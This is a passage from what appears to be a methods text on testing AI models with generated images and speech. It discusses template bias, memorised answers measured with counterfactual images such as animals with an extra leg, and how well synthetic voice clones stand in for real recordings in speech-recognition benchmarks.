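Paraphrasing alone seems to affect the results of current models less than it did in 2022. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Two paraphrases of the instructions changed the gap between Black and White names by −0.01 and −0.02 points on a five-point scale. But the gap was only 0.047 points, and the intervals around the two changes reach 0.07 or 0.08, so a paraphrase could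 double or cancel the gap without the experiment detecting it. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), which audited the fictional people that 12 models invented, also reports stable results under different prompt conditions.

Changing the form of the question has a much larger effect. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models about one person or statement at a time, then asked them to choose between two. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete preference), a 70-billion-parameter model scored about 0.09 on one gender benchmark when it judged items singly and 0.82 when it had to choose. Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret this as hidden bias that comparison brings out. But the forced choice may instead magnify a slight preference, since a model that leans a little towards one option can pick it every time. In that case, the two forms measure different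 things, and neither result shows that the other is wrong.

Mentioning the tested property in a prompt also changes the answers. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) replaced "the word that immediately comes to mind" with "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind", among other changes. Across six open models, prompts that mentioned gender or looked like a test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published benchmarks, the measured bias sometimes reversed. These wordings are not equivalent, so this is not a pure case of template bias, but it is a reason to check whether a prompt reveals what is being tested.

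### Wording and layout in generated images

When the stimuli are generated images, the prompt's wording affects the generator first. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave two commercial generators four short descriptions of a person that most people would consider interchangeable, and produced 400 images for each. A face-analysis program then labelled the people as men or women, and the table gives the share labelled as men.

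| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 images, the standard error is at most 2.5 points, so more seeds would barely change the estimates. The labelling program surely made some errors, but its errors would have to differ greatly between prompts to produce a spread of 72 points.

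An experimenter might use GPT Image 1.5 to test whether a network detects people less reliably on sand than on grass. If the prompt uses "a human being", nearly everyone in the pictures is a man, and if it uses "someone", most are women. The wording changes the measured effect of sand only if sand affects the network's detection of men and women differently. Balestrio studied the generators and did not test networks for such a difference, so the table shows how a template can bias a result but is not evidence that one has.

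Smaller changes in wording matter too. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) asked generators for objects intended for particular groups of people and measured how much the objects differed between groups. Changing "a car for" a group to "a car designed for" it, with the same change for sofas, lowered one of the bias scores by 10.6%. Yet single templates remain common. *EmergencyBias* (2026) built all 60 of its emergency prompts from one sentence, which asks for "the visible reaction and behavior" of a nearby person, and used them to produce 4,200 images with seven generators. That phrase may encourage dramatic poses, but this can't be tested without comparing images from prompts that are worded differently.

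An experimenter may not see the whole template. Some image generators process the prompt with a language model that also receives built-in instructions from its developers. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that these instructions can introduce assumptions about gender and other traits before image generation begins. Rewording the visible prompt doesn't change the built-in instructions, so using a second generator with different instructions is a better test.

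The evidence on composition, such as one centred object that fills most of the frame, is indirect. Wu and colleagues describe many seeds collapsing into a few kinds of image, which makes a shared layout likely when all the images come from one prompt. Sarkar's shape classifier had learned to associate each shape with its own third of the picture, which suggests how a shared layout could distort a test. If every test image had a centred shape, a classifier that relied entirely on position would get every image right for the shape it had learned in the middle and every image wrong for the other two. Neither study measured the effect of a centred layout against that of another layout. An experimenter can easily make this comparison by pasting the same cut-out cow at several sizes and positions on both backgrounds.

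### Carrier sentences, stock voices and spoken questions

In speech, a *carrier sentence* is a fixed sentence around the word under test, such as "Say the word … again". It can affect the result by making the word easier to predict or by changing how the generator stresses it. McGhee and colleagues avoided this problem by synthesising single words. VoiceBBQ has the problem on a large scale because its spoken descriptions are filled-in templates that people wrote for BBQ. Choi and colleagues grouped their results by social category, which combines results from different templates. None of these experiments compared different carrier sentences, so the size of the effect is unknown.

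A stock voice is similarly a template, because it gives every sentence one speaker's pace, pitch and clarity. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) used Gemini's text-to-speech system to make 11,200 spoken multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean. One stock voice, Orus, read all the male versions, and another, Zephyr, read all the female ones. They conclude that audio language models are fairly robust to gender, but the experiment can't separate the effect of gender from the effects of these two particular voices. If Zephyr speaks more clearly, for example, that could hide a real effect of gender. VoiceBBQ has four voices for each combination of gender and accent, so researchers could check this directly by comparing the effect of gender across pairs of voices.

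Wei and colleagues varied the order in which the voice reads the answer options. Reversing it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 0.5 to 6.75 points in all 14 combinations of accent and voice. Averaged over the seven accents in their figures, accuracy was 0.75 points higher with Zephyr, the female voice, than with Orus in the original order, but 1.07 points lower in the reversed order. With 400 questions per condition, chance could easily explain differences this small. Still, an experimenter who used only one order might have reported a slight advantage or a slight disadvantage for the female voice, depending on the order chosen.

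Other speech experiments have found larger effects from how the question is asked. The age gap in Tam and Chen's results reversed when they asked for a diagnosis first, and UniSRM's bias against added silence appeared only in comparisons. None of these studies varied the question that a vision-language model answers about a generated image, so they support the concern for such models only by analogy.

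### Crossing templates with the target property

The basic remedy is to use several templates and combine each with every value of the target property, so that each template gives its own estimate of the effect. *IMPLICIT-Bench* follows this pattern with triplets of prompts. Each triplet presents one scene in neutral, stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions, and the scene varies between triplets.

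A test for template bias can be badly misleading without crossing. When Vohra and Ravikiran first compared their paraphrases, the wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants relative to White ones by 0.32 points, mostly because the two groups of names had appeared on applications of different quality in that part of the experiment. Under the original wording, the two sets of applications had average ratings of 2.96 and 3.39. Comparing wordings on the same applications reduced the apparent effect to −0.01.

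An average over the templates hides the disagreement that the crossing was meant to reveal. A report of the invented experiment should give the three effects, +8, +6 and −5, alongside their mean of +3, and note that one has the opposite sign. For a similar reason, *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models to people in India, reports both the size of the gap between social groups and how consistently the groups keep the same order across prompt settings. Claude Opus 4.7 had moderate gaps but the most stable order, which an average gap alone wouldn't show.

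Leaving out one template at a time tests whether the average depends on any one of them. In the invented example, the mean is +0.5 without A, +1.5 without B and +7 without C. The size varies widely, but the sign is positive every time, even though template C's own effect is negative. Checking only the sign can therefore make a result look more consistent than it is, and the method doesn't replace the list of separate effects.

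A count of templates can also exaggerate their variety. Marcuzzi and colleagues built 54 prompt variants by combining three openings, three instructions and three endings in two orders. This design is good for finding out which part of a prompt matters. But the variants all reuse the same nine phrases, so they are much less informative about wordings in general than 54 independently written prompts would be.

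### Prompts written by a language model

Writing dozens of independent prompts by hand is slow, while a language model can produce hundreds in minutes. But the generated prompts may also share a template, because a single model tends to repeat the same sentence patterns and adjectives. A set of 500 may therefore be closer in variety to prompts built from one template than to 500 independent prompts.

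*Say It Another Way* (2025) compared paraphrases that a language model wrote freely with ones written under explicit instructions about what to vary. The controlled paraphrases revealed sensitivities in the tested models that the free ones did not. Free paraphrases may stay too close to the original, in which case stable results across them are only weak evidence that a model is insensitive to wording.

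A few words can also bias a whole set. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) steered a language model towards occupation prompts that produce more images of men. With strong steering, prompts that produced mostly images of women almost disappeared, mainly because the language model added new words associated with men. The words that an unsteered language model habitually uses could have a similar but smaller effect.

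One compromise is to have people write the initial scenarios and then expand them automatically. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, began with 20 to 40 handwritten scenarios for each bias and expanded them to between 500 and 1,000 prompts. The real variety comes from the handwritten scenarios, so an analysis should group the prompts by scenario. Researchers can also check for template bias by having two unrelated language models and a person each write a share of the prompts, then comparing the measured effect across writers. If the effect differs between writers, the writer's style is acting as a template.

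### When one template is enough

A single template is enough when the claim covers only that template. A company whose product always asks a vision-language model the same question needs to know how the model answers that question, and an average over 50 other wordings would be less useful. As Vohra and Ravikiran put it, "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." One template can also refute a universal claim. If a network is claimed to ignore the speaker's gender, but its output changes with gender across matched clips of one carrier sentence, the claim is false regardless of the results for other sentences.

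Fixing the template also removes one source of variation, which makes a small effect easier to detect. A phonetician comparing two vowels has good reason to keep the carrier sentence the same. In the invented example, −5 is correct for template C, but the experimenter would be wrong to report it as the effect of grass on recognizing cows in general.

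## Memorised associations in the generator and in the tested network

Rewording a prompt can reveal a template bias, but it may have little effect on associations the model learned in training. A *memorised association* is a learned pairing, such as "dog" with "four legs", that a model reproduces regardless of the prompt or input. The generator may draw a dog with four legs when the prompt asks for five, or the tested network may answer "four" when the picture clearly shows five. The training data may also have included the picture, or the standard answer to the question about it, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence of what the network can recognise.

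Some experimenters provoke the effect on purpose with *counterfactual images*, in which one element differs from its usual form. They measure the *bias rate*, the share of answers that match the usual form instead of what the picture shows.

### When the generator draws the familiar form

*Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that when the team was making its stimuli and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, the model often drew the usual four. An experimenter who misses this will attribute the generator's error to the tested network. If 30% of the supposed five-circle images really show four, even a network that counts perfectly will have a measured bias rate of 30%.

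A vision-language model is a poor manipulation check here because it may have learned the same association and report four circles even on correctly altered images, so people have to check the images themselves. The researchers also simplified the generator's task by having GPT-4o draw the altered car logos separately, then placing them on pictures of cars by hand.

### Ninety-one animals with an extra leg

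The benchmark in that paper, VLMBias, has seven tasks. For the animal task, the language model o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side. Gemini then edited each picture to add one leg, in four separate attempts. The researchers inspected the results, rejected those with the wrong number of legs, and kept one clear picture per animal. This left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. (The list is slightly less varied than it looks, since it includes both the gnu and the wildebeest, which are the same animal.)

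Only the animal and logo pictures are generated images. Programs drew the pictures for the other five tasks. The table gives the average results of five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Task | Source | Pictures | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals | Generator | 91 | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | Generator | 69 | 6.13% | 92.99% |
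| Stars and stripes on flags | Code | 40 | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | Code | 48 | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | Code | 28 | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Code | 132 | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | Code | 56 | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average of the tasks | | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The published total of 1,392 images includes each picture at three sizes. The 69 logo pictures show only five altered logos, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes, on different cars and shoes.

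Both averages slightly understate the effect because half of the illusion pictures are unaltered originals, for which the well-known answer is correct. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%. Excluding the originals lowers average accuracy across the seven tasks to about 13% and raises the bias rate to about 80%.

The argument that the models answered from memory has four premises: they knew the original, the change was visible, the question was neutral, and the errors matched the usual answer. Each premise must remain plausible after considering other explanations of the low scores.

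### Knowing the usual count is not the same as counting

The five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. This supports the first premise but doesn't show that they can count. A model that has learned that a Go board has 19 lines in each direction can get the original right without counting, and might be unable to count 20 lines on any board. The low score on altered boards therefore doesn't separate reliance on memory from difficulty with counting.

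Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, reduced this problem by keeping most counts small. They used Google's Nano Banana image generator to make ordinary pictures and then changed the number of one part, for example giving a rabbit four ears. People checked every pair, and the team regenerated those that failed. The set has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects.

The team tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong count for 11.4%. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on altered images than the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%.

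These scores are far higher than those on VLMBias. Average accuracy was still 46.8% when the models had to supply the number themselves, so the answer options aren't the main reason. Smaller counts, newer models and easier objects could all have contributed.

Weak counting also limited accuracy on altered images, which fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary images, accuracy didn't decline as the count rose, presumably because knowing the usual number made up for weak counting. The effect of count complicates comparisons between kinds of object. Altered bugs had the lowest accuracy, 20%, and a bias rate of 73%, but bugs also tend to have many legs, which makes counting them harder.

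The two datasets give conflicting results on how bias changes with model size. On VLMBias, the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models had a bias rate of 67.94%, compared with 52.56% for the smaller one, and the larger of two Pixtral models was also more biased. The VLMBias team suggests that larger models have memorised more. In CounterCount, however, larger models within a family were generally less biased, with Gemma-3 as the exception. A larger model may well have learned the usual counts more thoroughly and also be better at counting, so it could be more or less biased overall.

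### Whether the change is visible

People could see the extra legs in VLMBias. In a study with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second counted correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34.44% of the time. So people show the same bias when they see an image only briefly, but they were still much more accurate than the models, which scored 2.12%. The study covered only the animals, so it can't rule out poor visibility in the other tasks.

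In CounterCount, 25 people answered each altered image, and the majority answer was correct for 97.5% of the images. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right on about 98% of the images. The result shows that the images are clear enough for a group to agree on the right answer, but it isn't directly comparable to the accuracy of a model that answers once per image.

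Logo size also matters. On VLMBias, the models were right about 17.57% of the shoe logos but only 0.44% of the car logos, which take up much less of the picture. Some models, including o4-mini, could count four stripes on an Adidas logo against a white background, so the team made the task harder by putting the logos where people usually see them. This gave the models a familiar context, but it also changed the size and surroundings of the stripes. Enlarging the files from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy across all tasks by only 2.85 points. That is weak evidence against a visibility problem, because a logo fills the same share of the picture after it is enlarged.

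The team also examined a smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, in which a vision encoder converts the picture into numbers for a language model. They trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using the encoder's output, and it was right 95.26% of the time on new pictures. A probe using activations from the language model's last layer was right 89.08% of the time. Yet the complete model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The team concludes that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides this information with memorised knowledge.

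This conclusion has two weaknesses. First, if the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, as in the main set, the probe may have detected traces of the edit rather than the extra leg. Editing the four-legged pictures without changing their legs would remove that difference. Second, a probe could tell four plain rectangles from five 99.42% of the time, but the complete model did so only 65.52% of the time, even though rectangles have no usual number. Some of the gap for animals may therefore come from a general failure to use the information the encoder supplies.

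Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects, provides clearer evidence that a network can find the extra leg. It returns a position for each leg, and counting those positions gave the right answer for 74.36% of the altered animals.

Some models may be unable to count the legs even with a hint. o4-mini was given two labelled examples, one with four legs and one with five, and told that the next animal had an unusual number. Its bias rate fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. The remaining 79% of its answers were wrong in some other way. If o4-mini could count the legs but normally gave the familiar answer instead, the hint should have raised its accuracy far more. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but it may have copied "five" from the example, which is the correct answer for three quarters of the set.

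A model may also see five legs and have good reason to answer "four". Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 really shows five legs and that a network's visual evidence gives the right number 95% of the time. When the evidence indicates five legs, the probability that there really are five is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.002 .$$

"Four" is a much better answer than "five" for ordinary pictures. The probe avoided this problem because it was trained on a set designed to distinguish the two kinds, in which five legs were not rare.

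If sensible caution explained all the errors, warning a model about unusual pictures should greatly improve its accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and instructed them to count only what was visible. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Either the warning did little to change the models' expectations, or sensible caution explains only a small part of the errors.

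### Neutral wording

The main VLMBias questions avoid naming the subject, as in "How many legs does this animal have?" Naming it, for example by writing "Sudoku" instead of "puzzle", lowered the average accuracy of two models from 18.42% to 13.67%. Most of the drop came from the questions about chess pieces, and accuracy on animals didn't change. CounterCount's questions name the subject, but replacing the name with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", also made almost no difference. For a familiar animal, the picture alone seems enough to make a model give the usual count.

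In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the main prompts of the PriVE-Bench benchmark deliberately draw attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. These drops combine the effects of memory and a misleading suggestion. The first premise is also weaker here than in VLMBias, since GPT-5 got more than a fifth of the originals wrong.

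PriVE-Bench extends the evidence beyond counting to missing objects, fashion logos and the usual features of everyday things. It also tests whether a closer view helps. Crops and enlarged panels improved the results of the two closed models, but had little effect or a negative one on several open models.

A neutral question can still be unclear. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) reran four VLMBias tasks with the pictures upside down, with reworded questions, or with both. The reworded animal question asks the model to count the *visible* legs and report them as "ITEMs". Across 14 models, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 13.3% with the pictures upside down, 15.0% with the new wording and 20.7% with both.

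The improvement was largest for animals, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 39.9% with both changes, so it can extract the right count from many of these pictures. Alam attributes the improvements to making the picture and prompt less familiar. But "the visible legs in this image" is also a clearer request than "the legs of this animal", which someone could read as a question about the species. Adding "visible" to the original question, without the ITEMs, would show how much the clearer wording matters.

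### What a high bias rate can mean

The bias rate distinguishes errors that match the usual answer from other errors. A model with 20% accuracy might give the usual answer every time it is wrong, or its errors might be scattered among many numbers. About 91% of errors in VLMBias matched the usual answer, as did 77% in CounterCount. If the errors in CounterCount had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, only a third would have matched.

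An error that matches the usual number need not come from memory. Every altered animal in VLMBias has exactly one extra leg, so a model that overlooks one leg gives the usual number by accident. CounterCount also includes edits that remove parts, and its bias rate was 64% to 67% for removals and 22% to 36% for additions. Overlooking a leg can't make a three-legged dog appear to have four. A model might assume that the missing leg is hidden behind another one, but that assumption also comes from knowing how many legs dogs have.

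The pattern around an element can produce the same kind of error. In the VLMBias grids, the number of marks in each cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The team invented these grids, so no model could have learned the count from earlier examples, but 43.45% of the answers matched what the surrounding cells would suggest. Similarly, a medical task in PriVE-Bench replaces the tumour region of one kind of MRI scan with the same region from another kind. A model that judges by the surrounding tissue will miss the mismatch. In both cases, the bias rate measures how often a model gives an expected answer, regardless of why the model gave it.

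### Removing the background

Removing the background from the VLMBias pictures raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. The team concludes that the background prompts the models to give the familiar answer.

However, errors that didn't match the usual answer rose from about 7% to 27%. So as the bias rate fell, correct answers and miscounts increased by roughly equal amounts.

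Removing the background also changes more than one property. For the logos and animals, a program cut the target out of its surroundings, which removed clutter as well as context. In the follow-up with LLaVA-OneVision-S, the team cropped the picture to the lower half, which removed most of the animal along with the background and made the legs fill more of the frame. For some of the drawn images, such as flags, the new version differed substantially from the original. Any of these changes could make counting easier.

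CounterCount includes a more tightly controlled test that blurs everything except the parts to be counted, which stay sharp and keep their size and position. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8. The paper gives the same two figures for the warning about altered images, which may be a coincidence. The gain is much smaller than the 21 points in VLMBias, perhaps partly because a sharp leg or feather can still identify the animal. But the difference also suggests that much of the VLMBias gain may have come from clearer or larger targets.

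The evidence from attention weights is also mixed. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave lower attention weights to the relevant parts when they answered with the usual count. In VLMBias, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave high weight to all five circles of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four". High attention weights may help a model count correctly, but they don't guarantee it.

### The same picture under a different rule

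Alam altered the rule and left the picture unchanged, which avoided doubts about image editing. Alam gave 14 models pictures of finished games of noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes, and asked them to name the winner or the loser. Half of the questions used the usual rule and half reversed it, so that three in a row loses at noughts and crosses, for example. Alam calls it *semantic fixation* when a model keeps to the familiar interpretation despite the stated rule.

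Some prompts also replaced "winner" and "loser" with invented tags, and others used the tags and explained that one meant a favourable outcome. Each table cell gives accuracy under the usual rule, then under the reversed rule, averaged over the four games.

| Form of the question | 14 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, "winner" and "loser" | 67.1% / 52.5% | 88.0% / 76.4% |
| Direct answer, invented tags | 65.4% / 63.1% | 88.1% / 78.4% |
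| Direct answer, tags explained | 66.2% / 53.5% | 88.6% / 74.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, "winner" and "loser" | 85.0% / 74.1% | 99.8% / 99.7% |

Most of the difficulty with the reversed rule seems to come from the familiar meaning of winning rather than from the rule's logic. The invented tags keep the logic the same but almost remove the average gap, and explaining the tags brings the gap back. Several models also scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. On Reversi, for example, Molmo2-4B was right only 22.2% of the time under the reversed rule, which suggests that it often applied the usual one.

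GPT-5.2 fits this pattern less well. The tags reduced its gap only from 11.6 points to about 9.7, while reasoning step by step removed it. Its gap may therefore come mostly from having to answer immediately. On average, the gap also appeared when models received the board as text, so the experiment is about memorised rules more than memorised images.

Reasoning is less effective on altered pictures. In CounterCount, turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of four open models by an average of 3.8 points. The main scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 come from runs with reasoning turned off, so they may understate what these models can do. On VLMBias, GPT-5 reasoned before answering and scored 84.72% on the chess pieces but only 4.76% on the animals. Checking a board square by square may be easier than telling overlapping legs apart.

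### Illusions with well-known answers

Textbooks and websites print classic illusions together with the answers, so a model that correctly calls the two central circles of the Ebbinghaus illusion equal may have recognised the illusion and repeated the answer instead of comparing the circles. All five models tested in VLMBias could name the illusions and state the standard answers.

The team therefore made altered versions in which the standard answer is wrong, for example by making the central circles actually different in size. The models gave the well-known answer almost as often for the altered versions (about 76.3%) as for the originals (78.0%). GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy on the originals, 92.17%, and the lowest on the altered versions, 5.05%.

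The pairs show that GPT-4.1's score on the originals is not evidence that it judges size well, although a test with only the originals would have made it look excellent. The pairs don't prove that memory overrode the visual input, because some of the differences may have been too small for the models to detect. Testing larger differences, or the same circles without the surrounding ones, would help to settle this.

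A model trained after a stimulus set is published may have learned from its pictures and answers. VLMBias, for example, has been public since 2025, so a later model's high score on it could reflect memory of the altered animals themselves. An experimenter with a generator can check for this by making new pictures with the same procedure and comparing scores on the old and new sets.

### Expected words in speech

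None of these experiments used sound, but speech recognisers could make an equivalent error. Many of them choose each word partly by what usually follows the preceding words. After "she spread the toast with", a recogniser might write "butter" even if the speaker said "batter".

An experimenter could test for this by inserting the same recording of "batter" into one sentence that makes "butter" likely and another that doesn't. If "butter" appears more often in transcripts of the first sentence, the expected wording is the cause, because the sound is the same in both. An audio language model that answers questions about a clip could be tested the same way, with a recording that contradicts a familiar fact.

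The generator and the manipulation check can also fail with speech. A text-to-speech system may pronounce an unusual word like a more common one, and a speech recogniser used to check the clip may transcribe the expected word. As with the altered animals, human listeners should check the unexpected word.

### Novel objects and altered familiar ones

An experimenter should use invented objects with no usual number of parts to test whether a network can count parts, and familiar objects with an altered number of parts to test how strongly the usual number affects its answers. Using both, with parts of similar size and arrangement, separates the effect of memory from the difficulty of counting. The accuracies in this table are invented.

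| | Four parts | Five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar animal that usually has four | 98% | 10% |
| Invented object | 85% | 60% |

Accuracy on the familiar animal falls by 88 points when it has five legs instead of four. Accuracy on the invented object, which has no usual number of parts, falls by 25 points when it gains a fifth part, so 25 of the 88 points probably come from five parts being harder to count than four. The other 63 points come from familiarity, which raises accuracy by 13 points when the animal is normal and lowers it by 50 when it isn't. Without the invented object for comparison, an experimenter might attribute all 88 points to memory.

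The set should include removals as well as additions, and changes of more than one, so that a habit of miscounting by one isn't mistaken for memory. The invented objects should also be checked for resemblance to familiar ones. If an invented creature looks like a dog, the generator may draw it with four legs and the tested network may report four, whatever number was intended or drawn.

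## Whether results on generated stimuli hold for real recordings and photographs

A speech recogniser may handle generated clips differently from recordings of people, even if the clips have the right properties, varied templates and no memorised answers. Whether this matters depends on the research question, because results on generated and real inputs can agree in four ways.

| Kind of agreement | What has to match |
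|---|---|
| Ranking | The order of the tested networks, from best to worst |
| Error level | Each network's error rate |
| Item difficulty | Which sentences or scenes cause errors |
| Effect size | How much difference the target property makes |

Suppose two speech recognisers transcribe the same sentences spoken in a standard and a regional accent, first by real speakers and then by cloned voices. The word error rates are invented.

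| | Standard accent | Regional accent | Average | Effect of accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A, real speakers | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 points |
| Recogniser A, clones | 14% | 16% | 15% | 2 points |
| Recogniser B, real speakers | 15% | 25% | 20% | 10 points |
| Recogniser B, clones | 19% | 21% | 20% | 2 points |

The clones give the correct ranking and average error rates, but only a fifth of the real effect of accent. Cloning that weakens accents would produce this pattern. Conversely, if recogniser A had error rates of 4% and 14% on the clones, its average error rate would be 6 points too low, but the effect of accent would be correct.

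In symbols, let $g_t$ be the error rate on generated stimuli minus the rate on real ones when the target property has the value $t$. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{generated}} - \Delta_{\text{real}} = g_1 - g_0 .$$

A gap that is the same for both values cancels, as a shared artefact can within a matched pair.

### Copying 507 recordings step by step

Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, measured agreement on ranking, error level and item difficulty for Turkish speech recognition. They started with 507 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection in which volunteers read sentences into their own devices. They then made a series of synthetic copies, most of them closer to the original than the one before:

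1. A stock voice from the XTTS-v2 generator reads the sentence.
2. The stock voice closest in pitch to the real speaker reads it.
3. A clone of the speaker reads it. The sample for the clone is a different recording that, according to a speaker-embedding model, comes from the same person.
4. A program gives the clone the recording channel of the original. It matches the balance of frequencies and the loudness, adds background noise taken from the original's quiet moments, and applies MP3 compression.
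5. The clone also speaks at the original's rate.

The team also tried the channel on the stock voice alone, and made an "oracle" clone from the same recording it was meant to copy. Six recognisers transcribed all the real recordings and copies. Item agreement is the rank correlation between a sentence's word error rate on the real recording and on the copy, averaged over recognisers. A value of 1 means the same sentences are hard in both, and 0 means no relation.

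| Copy made with XTTS-v2 | Item agreement | Gap in error rate (points) | Size of gap, ignoring sign | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | .38 | −5.7 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Stock voice, matched pitch | .38 | −7.9 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Stock voice, real channel | .35 | −1.8 | 1.9 | 45 |
| Clone | .44 | +0.5 | 3.6 | 32 |
| Clone, real channel | .44 | +5.2 | 5.2 | 19 |
| Clone, real channel and rate | .41 | +13.5 | 13.5 | 3 |
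| Oracle clone | .51 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 32 |
| The same real recordings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 251 |

A negative gap means that the recognisers made fewer errors on the copies than on the real recordings. The stock voice was too easy to recognise, and adding the real channel corrected most of this without improving item agreement. Matching pitch alone widened the gap. The clone's average gap was only +0.5 points because positive and negative gaps partly cancelled, while the average size of the gap for individual recognisers was 3.6 points. Matching the speaking rate made the speech much harder to recognise. The team did not measure intelligibility separately, so the generator's speed control may be at fault.

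*Worth* expresses the error-level gap as a number of real recordings. Let $W$ be a recogniser's error rate on all the real recordings, $W(S)$ its rate on the synthetic set $S$, and $\hat{W}(n)$ its rate on $n$ real recordings drawn at random. The worth of $S$ is the $n$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat{W}(n) - W\bigr| = \bigl|W(S) - W\bigr| ,$$

averaged over recognisers. The stock voice's worth of 9 means that its 507 clips estimate the true error rate about as well as nine random real recordings would. The 507 originals are worth only 251 because the team chose them for having a matching second recording, so they aren't quite a random sample.

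Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of real recordings the synthetic set is worth. Synthesising more sentences in the same way would barely help, because most of the gap is systematic. This number depends only on the error level, so it does not directly measure ranking, item difficulty or the effect of a target property.

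### High item agreement with low worth

Results for two other generators, Chatterbox and VoxCPM2, show how far these measures can diverge. The team calculated ranking agreement for a larger panel of 19 recognisers using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Generator and copy | Item agreement (6 recognisers) | Ranking agreement (19) | Worth (6) | Worth (19) |
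|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox, stock voice | .41 | .90 | 56 | 66 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice, real channel | .35 | .90 | 26 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, clone | .55 | .95 | 21 | 23 |
| Chatterbox, clone, real channel | .50 | .91 | 122 | 70 |
| VoxCPM2, stock voice | .50 | .78 | 2 | 2 |
| VoxCPM2, clone | .62 | .85 | 3 | 4 |
| VoxCPM2, clone, real channel | .57 | .84 | 7 | 8 |

Cloning with Chatterbox significantly raised item agreement, from .41 to .55, but lowered the worth from 56 to 21. VoxCPM2's clones had the highest item agreement in the study but a worth of only 3, because the six recognisers' error rates were 10.2 points lower on them than on the real recordings. The ranking of the 19 recognisers on these clones was still fairly close to their ranking on the real recordings (τ = .85), with about 13 of the 171 pairs of recognisers in the opposite order.

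Such clones can sound very similar to the speaker and still be too easy for a recogniser. *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) reports listening tests in which people rated clones from one system, E2-TTS, as similar to the speaker as real recordings, with both scoring 4.37 out of 5. These ratings don't show that a recogniser will make as many errors on the clones as on real recordings.

The Chatterbox clone with the real channel had the highest worth, 122, with a 95% interval from 49 to 239. The interval for the real recordings is also wide, from 66 to 446. Tuncer and colleagues conclude that cloning and channel matching raise the worth from 9 to 122 with six recognisers and from 10 to 70 with 19, but these comparisons also switch generators, from the XTTS stock voice to Chatterbox. Within Chatterbox, the worth rose from 56 to 122 with six recognisers and only from 66 to 70 with 19,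 so switching generators explains nearly all of the gain with 19. The value of 122 is also the highest among many combinations, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

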